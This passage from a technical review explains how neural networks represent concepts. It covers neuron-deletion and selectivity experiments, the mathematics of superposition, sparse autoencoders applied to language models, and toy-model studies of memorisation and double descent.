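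Three decades later, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, deleted neurons from much larger networks. They trained a different kind of network on each of three datasets, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using either true labels or partly shuffled ones. They then set randomly chosen neurons to zero, more and more at a time, and measured how quickly accuracy on the training data fell. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, a "neuron" here means a whole feature map, the values that one filter produces across an image. Accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorised shuffled labels.

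The pattern also held in networks trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, data order and learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood deletions better than the five that generalised worst. In a separate set of 192 networks with different training settings, the correlation between resistance to deletion and test accuracy was 0.914.

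Morcos and colleagues explain this by capacity. Memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a pattern does, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something in use. A lookup table would also lose something with every deletion, but their other results fit the capacity explanation better. The memorising networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to all neurons at once, which does not single out any neuron. And the digit network had only 1,024 hidden neurons for 60,000 training images, far too few for each image to have its own neuron.

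They then tested the concept version by asking whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. For each neuron, they computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. If selective neurons carry the network's knowledge of the classes, deleting them should do the most damage. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. A neuron that looks like a cat detector may thus be one that the network can easily do without. But Morcos and colleagues tested only selectivity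 for whole classes, and they point out that the results may not carry over to neurons that detect smaller features.

Deleting neurons one at a time can also be misleading because, if several neurons do the same job, deleting any one of them may have little effect even when the job is essential (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020, *Selectivity considered harmful*). This may be why other deletion studies disagree. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Kanda and colleagues replicated the 2018 result, while Amjad and colleagues confirmed it for single neurons but found signs that selectivity helps when they deleted neurons cumulatively. Zhou and colleagues found that deleting a selective neuron reduced accuracy on particular classes, though not always the class it preferred, and that gains on other classes often made up for the loss. Studies of selective neurons in language models have also given mixed results.

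Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity during training, instead of deleting neurons. On CIFAR-10 they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing any test accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a change of only 2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network and dataset they tried. They also checked whether the penalty had moved the selectivity from single neurons into weighted sums of neurons, and found that the penalty had mostly suppressed it. A network can evidently classify images well with hardly any class-selective neurons before its output layer.

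Ordinary training produces such neurons anyway. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer network as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply at the start. In the early and middle layers it fell again within a few epochs (passes through the training data), and deleting selective neurons there did more damage early in training than later. Penalising selectivity from the beginning impaired learning, but penalising it only from epoch 5 onwards made no substantial difference. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective neurons in the middle of a finished network are left over from crude early solutions. In the last block of layers, however, selectivity stayed high, and throughout training deleting selective neurons did more damage than deleting random ones.

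So some neurons near the output do specialise in classes, and the network depends on them, but this does not show that such a neuron contains all the network's information about its class. Salehjahromi and colleagues make the same point about facts in language models, where a strong effect from changing one component may reveal only one important step in a process that involves many others.

### Do combinations of neurons save the view?

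A defender could assign concepts to combinations of neurons, which would keep a specific code for each item but give up the claim that each neuron has a single meaning. Morris and colleagues' network has 8,192 feed-forward neurons, which form about 33.5 million pairs, many more than the 2.28 million tokens it stored. But each neuron belongs to 8,191 of those pairs. If each pair stands for one item, each neuron helps represent thousands of items, which is a distributed representation by Hinton and colleagues' definition. The prediction about deletion would also no longer hold, because removing one neuron would affect every item whose pair includes it.

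Hinton and colleagues worked out how well such sharing can work for arbitrary items, where a lookup table seems most natural. In their example, a word activates u middle units, and each middle unit responds to w different words. Every active unit votes for all the elements of meaning found in any of its w words. An element becomes active only if every active unit votes for it. The right elements always pass this test. A wrong element passes only if each of the u units happens to have it among its other w − 1 words. If a proportion p of all words has the element, the probability of this is

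f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u.

Suppose each element of meaning occurs in 1% of words, each word activates 100 middle units and each unit responds to 200 words. A single unit then supports a given wrong element with a probability of about 86%, so it is nearly useless as a guide to meaning on its own. But the probability that all 100 units support that element is only about one in two million. The network therefore holds two words for every middle unit (200/100) with almost no errors.

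Too much sharing causes errors, however. If each unit responds to 400 words instead of 200, there are four words per unit, and the chance of activating a given wrong element rises to 16%. Making each element of meaning rarer reduces the errors, because fewer words share it. The number of items a group of neurons can hold therefore depends on both the number of neurons and how often their patterns collide.

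## How can a layer represent more features than it has neurons?

Superposition is the modern version of the idea behind Hinton and colleagues' voting scheme. Both depend on few items being active at once and on a nonlinear step that removes errors, but superposition represents items as directions instead of votes.

Suppose a layer has hidden width m and has to represent d features with values f₁, f₂, …, f_d, where a value of zero means that the feature is absent. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, a list of m numbers, and the hidden vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value:

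h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

The next layer can read feature i by multiplying each entry of h by the matching entry of wᵢ and adding up the products. If every direction has length 1, the result is

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

The sum on the right is the interference. The overlap wᵢ·wⱼ is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. A layer of width m can have at most m directions at right angles to one another, so with more than m features, some must overlap. In the one-concept-per-neuron view, each feature's direction lies along the axis of a different neuron, so none overlap.

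Feature directions can overlap so much that the feature values are lost. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder, a procedure that works out feature values from h, must recover every feature to a chosen accuracy.

### Two features in one dimension

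The smallest example has two features and a hidden width of 1. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The layer stores

h = f₁ − f₂,

so the two directions are +1 and −1. The decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU(x) means max(0, x), as in Freeborn's neurons. If only the first feature is active, h is 1 and the decoder returns 1 and 0. If only the second is active, h is −1 and the decoder returns 0 and 1. If neither is active, it returns two zeros. All three answers are right. If both are active, they cancel, h is 0 and the decoder misses both.

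Both features are active with probability p², which is therefore the expected squared error for each. The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the share of the variance that the decoder recovers is

1 − p² / [p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This comes to 89% for p = 0.1 and 99% for p = 0.01.

A linear decoder can only rescale h and add a constant. Both features contribute equally to the variation in h, so the best linear estimate of f₁ explains exactly half of its variance, however rare the features are. If the estimate rises when h goes from 0 to 1, it must fall by the same amount when h goes from 0 to −1, even though f₁ is 0 at both h = 0 and h = −1. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that a nonlinear decoder recovers almost perfectly.

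The layer could instead use its single dimension for f₁ alone, with the decoder always outputting zero for f₂. The total expected error is then p, compared with 2p² for the shared code, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. If the decoder outputs the average value of f₂ instead of zero, sharing is better only when p is below one third. At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error about fiftyfold.

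In a layer of width 2, three features can lie at angles of 120° to one another, so that every pair overlaps by −½. If one feature is active with value t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and ReLU sets the two wrong ones to zero. But if all three are active with the same value, they cancel and h is the same as when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

### What training finds

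Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces such codes. They invented the features, so they knew exactly what the network had to represent. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list of features x to a shorter hidden vector with a weight matrix W, then tried to rebuild the list with the same weights, a bias b and a ReLU:

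x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The loss was the squared error, weighted by how important each feature was.

With five features and a width of 2, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity. When the features were never zero, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were zero 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions like the pair in the one-dimensional example. When they were zero 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the network represented only as many features as it had dimensions.

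The loss shows why. For inputs where a single feature i is active with value 1, and with Iᵢ as the importance of feature i, Elhage and colleagues derive

Σ Iᵢ [1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ)]² + Σ Iⱼ [ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)]²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of representing features poorly or not at all, and the second is the cost of interference. In a linear network every overlap adds to the loss, and representing more than m features never pays. With a ReLU, negative overlaps cost nothing and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon overlap by about 0.31, and the trained network used a slightly negative bias to remove this, with somewhat longer directions to make up for the signal lost.

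The formula applies only to inputs with one active feature. When several are active, interference also distorts the readings of the active features, and contributions that are harmless separately can add up. This happens less often when features are sparser.

Elhage and colleagues studied a network with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. Depending on these values, the network dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension or represented both features in it. The network switched abruptly between these outcomes, at boundaries that broadly matched a direct calculation of which outcome had the lowest loss. With 400 equally important features and a width of 30, the network represented two features per dimension, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, over a wide range of sparsity. At other sparsity levels, the features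 formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

These shapes may be partly specific to the toy model, as Elhage and colleagues suspect. They found that features that always occurred together tended to take directions at right angles, while features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions. Shi and colleagues report that other loss functions and kinds of correlation produce different arrangements.

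In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons, keeping the best of 1,000 runs at each level of sparsity. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were active between 20% and 50% of the time, three neurons had one feature each, and the other two shared three features. When they were active 4% of the time or less, every feature had its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so each neuron helped represent four features. The one-concept-per-neuron view was therefore right for this network only when features were common.

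### How many features fit

The toy networks are tiny, but the number of available directions grows very quickly with width. Two random directions in a layer of width m typically overlap by about 1/√m, positively or negatively. The chance that they overlap by more than some limit ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2), which shrinks exponentially as m grows. N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so there is some set of N directions in which no pair exceeds the limit as long as N is below

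e^(mε²/4).

For overlaps of at most 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions at a width of 4,096. Doubling the width squares the number, so a width of 8,192 guarantees nearly 800 million.

Even if any two feature directions overlap only slightly, the overlaps can add up and prevent a decoder from reading a feature when many are active. If k features with random directions and values around 1 are active in a layer of m neurons, their interference on another feature is typically about √(k/m). In a layer of 4,096 neurons, 40 active features produce interference of about 0.1, which a bias can mostly remove. With 4,000 active features, the interference is about 1, as large as the signal. Whether a decoder can read the features therefore depends much more on how many are active together than on how many exist.

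Shi and colleagues collect the exact results, which depend on the decoder. The strictest case is a single linear map that has to recover every combination of at most k active features, with values between −1 and 1, to within an error of ε for each feature. They report a proof by Garg and colleagues that a width of

m = O(ε⁻² k² log d)

is enough, where O means "at most some constant times". For fixed ε below ½, k of at least 2 and at most of order log d, and sufficiently large d, the width must also be at least

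m = Ω_ε((k²/log k) · log(d/k)),

where Ω_ε means "at least some constant times", with a constant that depends on ε. Required width thus grows nearly with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

A decoder can do better by searching, for each input, for a small set of active features that would produce the observed h. This is called sparse optimisation, and it recovers the values exactly at a width of

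m = O(k log(d/k)),

provided the directions meet a condition that suitable random ones satisfy. Doubling the number of active features then roughly doubles the required width instead of nearly quadrupling it. But a network's next layer does not run such a search. It applies a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, and for that kind of decoder Shi and colleagues give no general width, because the answer depends on the nonlinearity and on how the features are distributed.

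Superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons, but it does not increase how much information the layer can hold. A layer with 4,096 values of 16 bits each can hold at most 65,536 bits. Sparse features usually need far less, since specifying which 50 of a million features are active takes only about 780 bits. Parameters are a tighter limit, and a network can run out of them long before it runs out of directions for features. Reading a million features from this layer, each with its own list of weights, takes about 4.1 billion parameters. For some families of tasks, computing new features also takes much more width than storing them.

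### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated features, but such neurons also occur without it. Suppose two neurons represent one feature each, so that the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45° changes the neurons' values to

(f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Both neurons now respond to both features. But the features' directions are still at right angles, and adding or subtracting the two neurons' values recovers each feature exactly. This is a distributed representation without interference, and the one-concept-per-neuron view is wrong about it even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

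Elhage and colleagues' first network has no ReLU on its hidden values. Rotating its hidden space does not change the output, because the output depends on the weight matrix W only through WᵀW, which stays the same. Adding a ReLU to each hidden neuron makes the neuron axes different from other directions, which favours features that line up with those axes.

Polysemantic neurons can also appear in ReLU layers with at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe one mechanism, incidental polysemanticity, which Lecomte and colleagues worked out in simplified settings and also observed in trained models. Random starting weights can happen to push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. Nobody has measured how many of the polysemantic neurons in a large model come from this mechanism, from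 rotation or from superposition.

Researchers also often identify what a neuron responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues cite, found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons, so a list of striking examples is weak evidence for whether a neuron stands for one concept or several. Polysemantic neurons are evidence against the one-concept-per-neuron view, whatever their cause, but they do not show that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

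### Width and loss

If interference limits how well a layer represents its features, wider layers should have lower loss by a predictable amount. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) works out that amount using a version of the toy model in which some features occur more often than others. The paper adjusts weight decay to control how many features the network represents. Weight decay normally shrinks weights during training, but it can also be reversed.

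With strong weight decay, the network represented only the most frequent features. The loss then came mainly from the features it left out, so the benefit of extra width depended on how common those were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the layer's width. With the weight decay reversed, the network represented all the features with overlapping directions, and the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. This is because the loss is the square of the interference, and the average squared overlap among many directions spread evenly through m dimensions is about 1/m. When the frequencies are very uneven, with α above about 1.5, the loss falls faster than 1/m.

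Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature. The last matrix of a language model contains one direction for each token in its vocabulary. These directions have to overlap because there are more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. Their average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The loss fitted a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^a, with a = 0.91 ± 0.04. The constant is needed because no model can predict text perfectly. At this exponent, doubling the width removes about 47% of the loss that depends on width.

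The overlap measurement is weak evidence about the effect of training, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The fitted exponent is better evidence. It is close to the predicted value of 1, though the difference exceeds the stated margin, and published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply 0.88 ± 0.06. But wider models in these families also tend to have more layers. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss from limited depth should fall at a similar rate, but they did not measure it separately. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis covers only the last matrix, not the layers in between. The fit is consistent with superposition causing the improvement, but it does not show that reducing interference in a language model would reduce its loss.

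### Finding the features of a trained model

Researchers choose the features in a toy network themselves, but in a language model they have to find them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained on the language model's hidden vectors. Its first layer turns a hidden vector into a much longer list of values, with a ReLU that sets many of them to zero. Its second layer approximates the hidden vector as a sum of learned directions, each scaled by one of these values. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the size of the values, so that only a few are active at a time. Researchers call each value a latent, since it may or may not match a feature of the language model.

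In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the hidden vectors. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Changing the values of latents changed the model's output in ways that fitted their descriptions.

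The researchers chose the number of latents, so these results don't show that one layer has millions of features. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Many of the remaining 12 million or so may overlap or split a single feature of the model into several. According to the release notes for Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of directions whether or not the layer is in superposition, so the length of the list can't be evidence for superposition.

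Accurate reconstruction also does not mean that the directions are right. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Two common designs of sparse autoencoder recovered about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another design found 99.9% of them in the same setting. Researchers have no list of the true directions in a real language model, so they cannot check in this way which of these outcomes they have.

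Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on language models while holding one set of weights at or near its random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of how well a written description predicts when a latent is active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test of editing the model's output through the autoencoder's latents. An autoencoder can therefore score well on these tests without learning the right directions. The results do not show that the method learns nothing, because the rest of each autoencoder still trained normally. Templeton and colleagues had already acknowledged having no rigorous way to check whether their features captured the model's computations.

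The best reply comes from tasks where researchers know what the model should represent. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a model that had learned chess from records of moves, where the position of every piece is known. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 on how well single latents matched properties of the board and 0.85 on rebuilding the board from reliable latents. The scores were only 0.11 and 0.01 on an untrained model of the same design, so the autoencoders had picked up something the model had learned. But they missed much of it, since linear probes, which researchers train on the correct answers, scored 0.98 on both measures.

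Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues also cover, used a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. They tested whether editing a few latents had the same effect as swapping in the hidden vector from a different sentence. Autoencoders with learned output directions did markedly better than ones whose output directions stayed random, whereas learning the directions made no clear difference in the editing test of Korznikov and colleagues.

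Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used probes instead of autoencoders. They chose over 100 features in advance and trained probes, each limited to a few neurons, to detect them in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, compound terms such as "social security" were spread over several neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. For one such term, summing the activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from other combinations of words. Middle layers had neurons that seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text, but the models did not always depend on them. Deleting one French neuron raised the loss by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest.

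This shows that language models use shared neurons for features that researchers chose independently. But Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the features outnumber the neurons, and a few of the shared neurons might respond to finer features that the phrases have in common. The evidence that features outnumber dimensions in the inner layers of language models is still indirect. A narrow layer can also store training examples as directions, and these are easier to count because researchers know how many they used.

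## What happens when a narrow network is trained on too few examples?

Elhage and colleagues drew fresh examples throughout training, so their toy networks never had a fixed training set to memorise. Henighan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on fixed sets of T examples, varying T between runs. The network stored the examples themselves as overlapping directions when T was small, and features of the data when T was large. Test loss rose at intermediate values of T. Henighan and colleagues concluded that overfitting in these networks consists of storing data points, rather than features, in superposition.

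### A polygon of examples

The data have 10,000 features. Each is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical example has about ten active features. Henighan and colleagues then scaled every example to length 1. As in the earlier toy model, the hidden vector is h = Wx and the output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

In the main experiment the hidden width m is 2, so every hidden vector is a point in a plane. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, summed over the features and averaged over the examples. Training took 50,000 steps, each using the whole training set, with weak weight decay and a learning rate that fell gradually to zero. Henighan and colleagues report that the long training, the use of the whole set and the falling learning rate all seemed important for the results.

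When the number of training examples, T, was small, the directions of the 10,000 features looked disordered. But the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon, with one vector at each corner. Henighan and colleagues call a direction that stands for one training example a data-point feature. They contrast it with a generalising feature, which stands for a property that many examples share.

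To follow the change from one to the other, they measured how much of the hidden space each example has to itself:

D(Xᵢ) = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ·hⱼ)².

Here hᵢ is the hidden vector of example Xᵢ, ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all examples, including Xᵢ. An example scores 1 if its hidden vector is at right angles to all the others. If the hidden vectors form a regular polygon of radius r, the numerator is r² and the denominator is r² times the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between hᵢ and each hidden vector. For three or more corners that sum is T/2, so every example scores 2/T, which equals m/T because m = 2. The measured values followed m/T for small datasets. The same formula gave low scores for the features when applied to the columns of W instead.

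If each hidden unit stood for one example, this network could store two examples. But the hidden layer has no ReLU, so its axes have no special status, and the result is about the layer's width. Parameters were not scarce, since W has 20,000 weights and b has 10,000 biases, which gives 30 parameters per example even at T = 1,000.

### Why a polygon can memorise

According to Henighan and colleagues, the network can memorise any number of examples in this way if the examples have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and if the computer's numbers have unlimited precision. They give the details in an accompanying notebook. The derivation below is independent of theirs.

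Examples with no negative entries can be at right angles only if they share no active features, so each feature belongs to at most one example. Suppose a feature has the value v in example i. Let uᵢ be the arrow of length 1 that points to corner i of the polygon, and give the feature the column r·v·uᵢ in W. Since example i has length 1, its columns add up to a hidden vector of exactly r·uᵢ. Now show the network example j, whose corner is at an angle θ from corner i. The feature's reading is r²v cos θ. With a bias of −(r² − 1)v, the output before the ReLU is

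v [r² cos θ − (r² − 1)] = v [1 − r²(1 − cos θ)].

When the network receives example i itself, θ is 0 and the output is v, as it should be. For every other example the output should be zero, and the ReLU makes it zero if r²(1 − cos θ) is at least 1. The two neighbouring corners, at an angle of 2π/T, are the hardest to silence, so the smallest radius that works is given by

r² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/T)).

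At this radius the network reproduces all T examples without error. With five examples, r² is about 1.45. A feature of value 1 has a reading of 1.45 for its own example and 0.45 for the neighbours, and a bias of −0.45 turns these into 1 and 0. With 100 examples, r² is about 507, so the readings are 507 and 506 and the bias has to be −506. A smaller radius would not work with any bias, because the bias shifts both readings equally and the gap between them has to be at least 1.

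The required r² grows roughly as T²/20, so doubling the number of examples quadruples it. Numerical precision limits how large r² can usefully be. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers around 500 are 2 apart, so 506 and 507 can't be told apart. In 32-bit precision, rounding alone causes errors of a few per cent once r² reaches a million, at about 4,400 examples. Training also limits r², because the weights have to grow large while weight decay shrinks them. In the trained networks, the lengths of the hidden vectors peaked at around T = 30 and fell rapidly in the middle range of dataset sizes, whereas exact recall would need them to keep growing. Recall was therefore probably approximate beyond a few dozen examples. For instance, if r² is half the required value at T = 100, the network returns each example together with half-strength copies of its two neighbours.

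The two hidden numbers only have to identify an example, not describe it, which takes less than seven bits for 100 examples. The output weights and biases store the example's contents. This works because the network processes one example at a time. Features, by contrast, occur about ten at a time, so their directions add up and interfere.

The derivation assumes that examples share no features, which is nearly true for small T. Two random examples have a 1% chance of sharing a feature, so on average an example shares one with one other example at T = 100 and with about ten others at T = 1,000. In a plane, the output for any feature is positive on one side of a straight line and zero on the other. A line can cut off one corner of a polygon or several adjacent corners, but it can't cut off two separated corners without also cutting off those between them. Two examples that share a feature therefore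 have to be neighbours. Each corner has only two neighbours, so exact recall becomes impossible well before T reaches 1,000.

Training sometimes failed even on small datasets. Olah and Henighan describe runs in which the points seemed to settle on two circles of different radii and never merge into one. A line can separate a point on the inner circle from all the others only if the outer circle has a wide gap there.

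### Five features out of 10,000

With large training sets, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the hidden vectors of the examples no longer formed a T-sided polygon. The network barely represented the other 9,995 features. Each of the five scored noticeably less than the 2/5 of a perfect pentagon, which Henighan and colleagues attribute to the many small contributions of those other features.

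A plane can hold a hundred examples but not a hundred features, probably because an example always arrives at the same strength, while the value of a feature varies. Suppose 100 features formed a polygon with r² = 507, and the biases were set so that a value of 0.5 came out as 0.5. A value of 0.6 would then come out as about 51, and 0.4 as zero. To reproduce a range of values, r² has to stay near 1, and then a bias can remove only small overlaps. Four directions at right angles or opposite to one another need no bias, and a fifth adds little error.

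Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative models of superposition*, show how much the number of features a network can represent depends on what counts as an error. They trained a width-2 network on 100 features with no ReLU and a loss that measured only the output for one target feature. The other features were usually present too, at a tenth of the target's maximum strength or less. Tested on one feature at a time, the network gave the right feature the highest output for 31 of the 100, and for more than 50 after training without the background features. A commenter objected that ignoring inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy, because a network must both store features and read them off without false positives. The polygon calculation supports this objection, because if only the highest output counts, a polygon of any radius works, and large weights are needed only to suppress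 the outputs of neighbouring features.

With only two dimensions, the network gains very little by learning features. Every example has length 1, so a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. On average each feature accounts for one ten-thousandth of that, so reproducing five features perfectly would reduce the loss to 0.9995. Outputting the average example regardless of the input gives a lower loss, about 0.9993. The network in the "generalising" regime has learned something that holds for new data, but it still reproduces almost none of their content.

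A wider network would do better. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) derives a critical width of order E log(n/E) for a similar network with n features, of which E are active on average. Below this width, most of the loss comes from features the network leaves out, and above it, most comes from interference. For n = 10,000 and E = 10, the formula gives about 70, up to an unknown constant factor, so a width of 2 is probably far too small. The paper also cites an experiment by Sarkar and Deka in which narrow networks, trained to imitate a language model, stopped improving at a loss set by the features they dropped.

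### Test loss between the two regimes

Henighan and colleagues trained networks on four random training sets of each size and averaged the test losses. The average rose and then fell again at sizes between those where the networks stored examples and those where they stored features. This is double descent as the dataset grows. Nakkiran and colleagues had already found it in image and translation networks, and Morris and colleagues later found it in language models.

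The test loss also peaked in networks wider than 2, so that width was not the cause. When Henighan and colleagues varied both the number of training examples (T) and the network's width (m), they found regions where adding data raised the test loss and regions where widening the network raised it. In networks with m = 4, which are easier to train, the peak was larger when weight decay was weaker or training was longer, and it disappeared when weight decay was a hundred times its usual strength.

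Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the width-2 experiment and published his results alongside the paper. He found the same two regimes with a disordered stretch between them, but his numbers differed. By his reading, the disorder began at about 700 examples in the original and about 100 in his networks, while generalising features appeared at 5,000 examples in the original and 20,000 in his. Test loss differed most, reaching about 1.01 in the original and as much as 5,000 in his replication. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could find the cause. Henighan and colleagues suspected a difference in some training setting and replied that they cared only that the transition existed.

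The discrepancy affects how severe the overfitting appears. With a test loss of 1.01, a network that has memorised its data does about 1% worse on new examples than one that outputs zero, whereas with a loss of 5,000 its outputs on new examples are very inaccurate. The replication supports the existence of a peak, but the peak's height remains uncertain by more than three orders of magnitude.

Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, each active ten times as often, and also found double descent. It persisted when he changed the loss function or added a ReLU to the hidden layer. In *More findings on maximal data dimension*, he reports that the peak came at datasets a tenth the size of those in the original.

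Many experiments on double descent add wrong labels to the training data, and Henighan and colleagues were struck that theirs had none, since the network's target is its own input. They put the error down to compression, because two numbers can't carry 10,000 features. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* explains the same point with ordinary linear regression, where the harmful part of the error on a new input x is

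Σ (1/σᵣ)(x·vᵣ)(uᵣ·E), summed over directions r.

E lists the errors that even the best possible linear model makes on the training examples. σᵣ measures how much the training inputs vary along the direction vᵣ, and uᵣ is the matching pattern across the examples. A term is large when the training inputs hardly vary along vᵣ, the new input lies far along vᵣ, and the errors in E line up with uᵣ. Directions with very little variation are most common when there are about as many examples as parameters, which is why the peak appears there. In tests on three real datasets and one artificial one, removing any of the three factors weakened or eliminated the peak. Patterns that the model cannot express have the same effect as random errors in E, and the toy network has many such patterns.

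The post also calls the contrast between data-point features and generalising features incorrect. A linear regression with more parameters than examples predicts by comparing a new input with each training input, and it often predicts well. A model that stores examples can therefore generalise, provided that new inputs resemble the stored ones. In the toy data they hardly do, since a new example has only a 1% chance of sharing a feature with any given training example. The objection does not affect the polygons and pentagons, but it counts against defining overfitting as the use of data-point features. Henighan and colleagues had themselves called the theory naive and said they expected it to be too simple.

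### How often a feature must appear

Jermyn also asked what determines the dataset size at which generalising features appear, and Henighan and colleagues offered two hypotheses. The first is that the network switches to these features when it can no longer fit the examples in, perhaps because weight decay limits the size of the weights. Stronger weight decay should then make the switch happen at a smaller dataset size. The second is that the network has to see a feature several times, in different combinations, before it can tell it apart from the features around it. The switch should then depend on how many times each feature occurs in the training set.

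Changing the weight decay did not change the dataset size at which the switch happened. When Jermyn varied how frequent the features were, the switch always came at about ten occurrences per feature. In the original data, each feature is active in one example in a thousand, so ten occurrences require about 10,000 examples. This is between the 5,000 of the original experiment and the 20,000 of Jermyn's replication. Hobbhahn's result also fits, since his features were ten times as frequent and his peak came at a tenth of the dataset size, although he also changed the number of features. The pattern was less clean in wider networks, and Jermyn doubted that it was the whole explanation.

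He then repeated single examples within a large training set. Two or three copies made no difference. With five copies of one example among 30,000, the network gave that example its own direction, which replaced one of the five features. When he repeated more than five examples, the network gave directions to five of them and learned no generalising features.

Jermyn explained this by comparing how much the loss falls in each case. Memorising an example reduces the loss by the example's squared length, which is 1, each time the example appears. A feature makes up about a tenth of an example on average, so learning it reduces the loss by only about 0.1 each time it occurs. Memorising an example that appears five times therefore reduces the loss by 5, while learning a feature that occurs 30 times reduces it by about 3. By this rough argument, which ignores constant factors, memorising an example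 should reduce the loss more than learning a feature once the number of copies exceeds T/n, the number of training examples divided by the number of features, whatever the sparsity. In his experiments, the boundary in large datasets lay near 0.4 T/n, while in smaller ones memorisation required more than T/n copies. Near the boundary, some networks learned a repeated example and lost it later in training.

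These experiments show that one small layer can use data-point features and generalising features together. The work reviewed by Nguyen and colleagues found that language models memorise often-repeated passages more readily. The experiments suggest this may be because repetition makes an exact copy useful enough to justify the space it takes up.

 

### The best fit and what training finds

The disordered stretch between the two regimes worried the researchers because the networks there might have been computing in a way that linear features in superposition can't describe. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan returned to it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), whose contents are preliminary. They trained networks with a variety of learning rates and found that much of the disorder came from training runs getting stuck, which is a particular risk with so few hidden dimensions.

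In the better-trained networks, a memorising solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, after which the generalising solution had a lower loss. As the dataset grew beyond about 1,000 examples, the network gradually shifted from storing single examples to storing clusters of examples with features in common. The geometry of the plane would suggest this shift, since examples that share a feature have to be neighbours.

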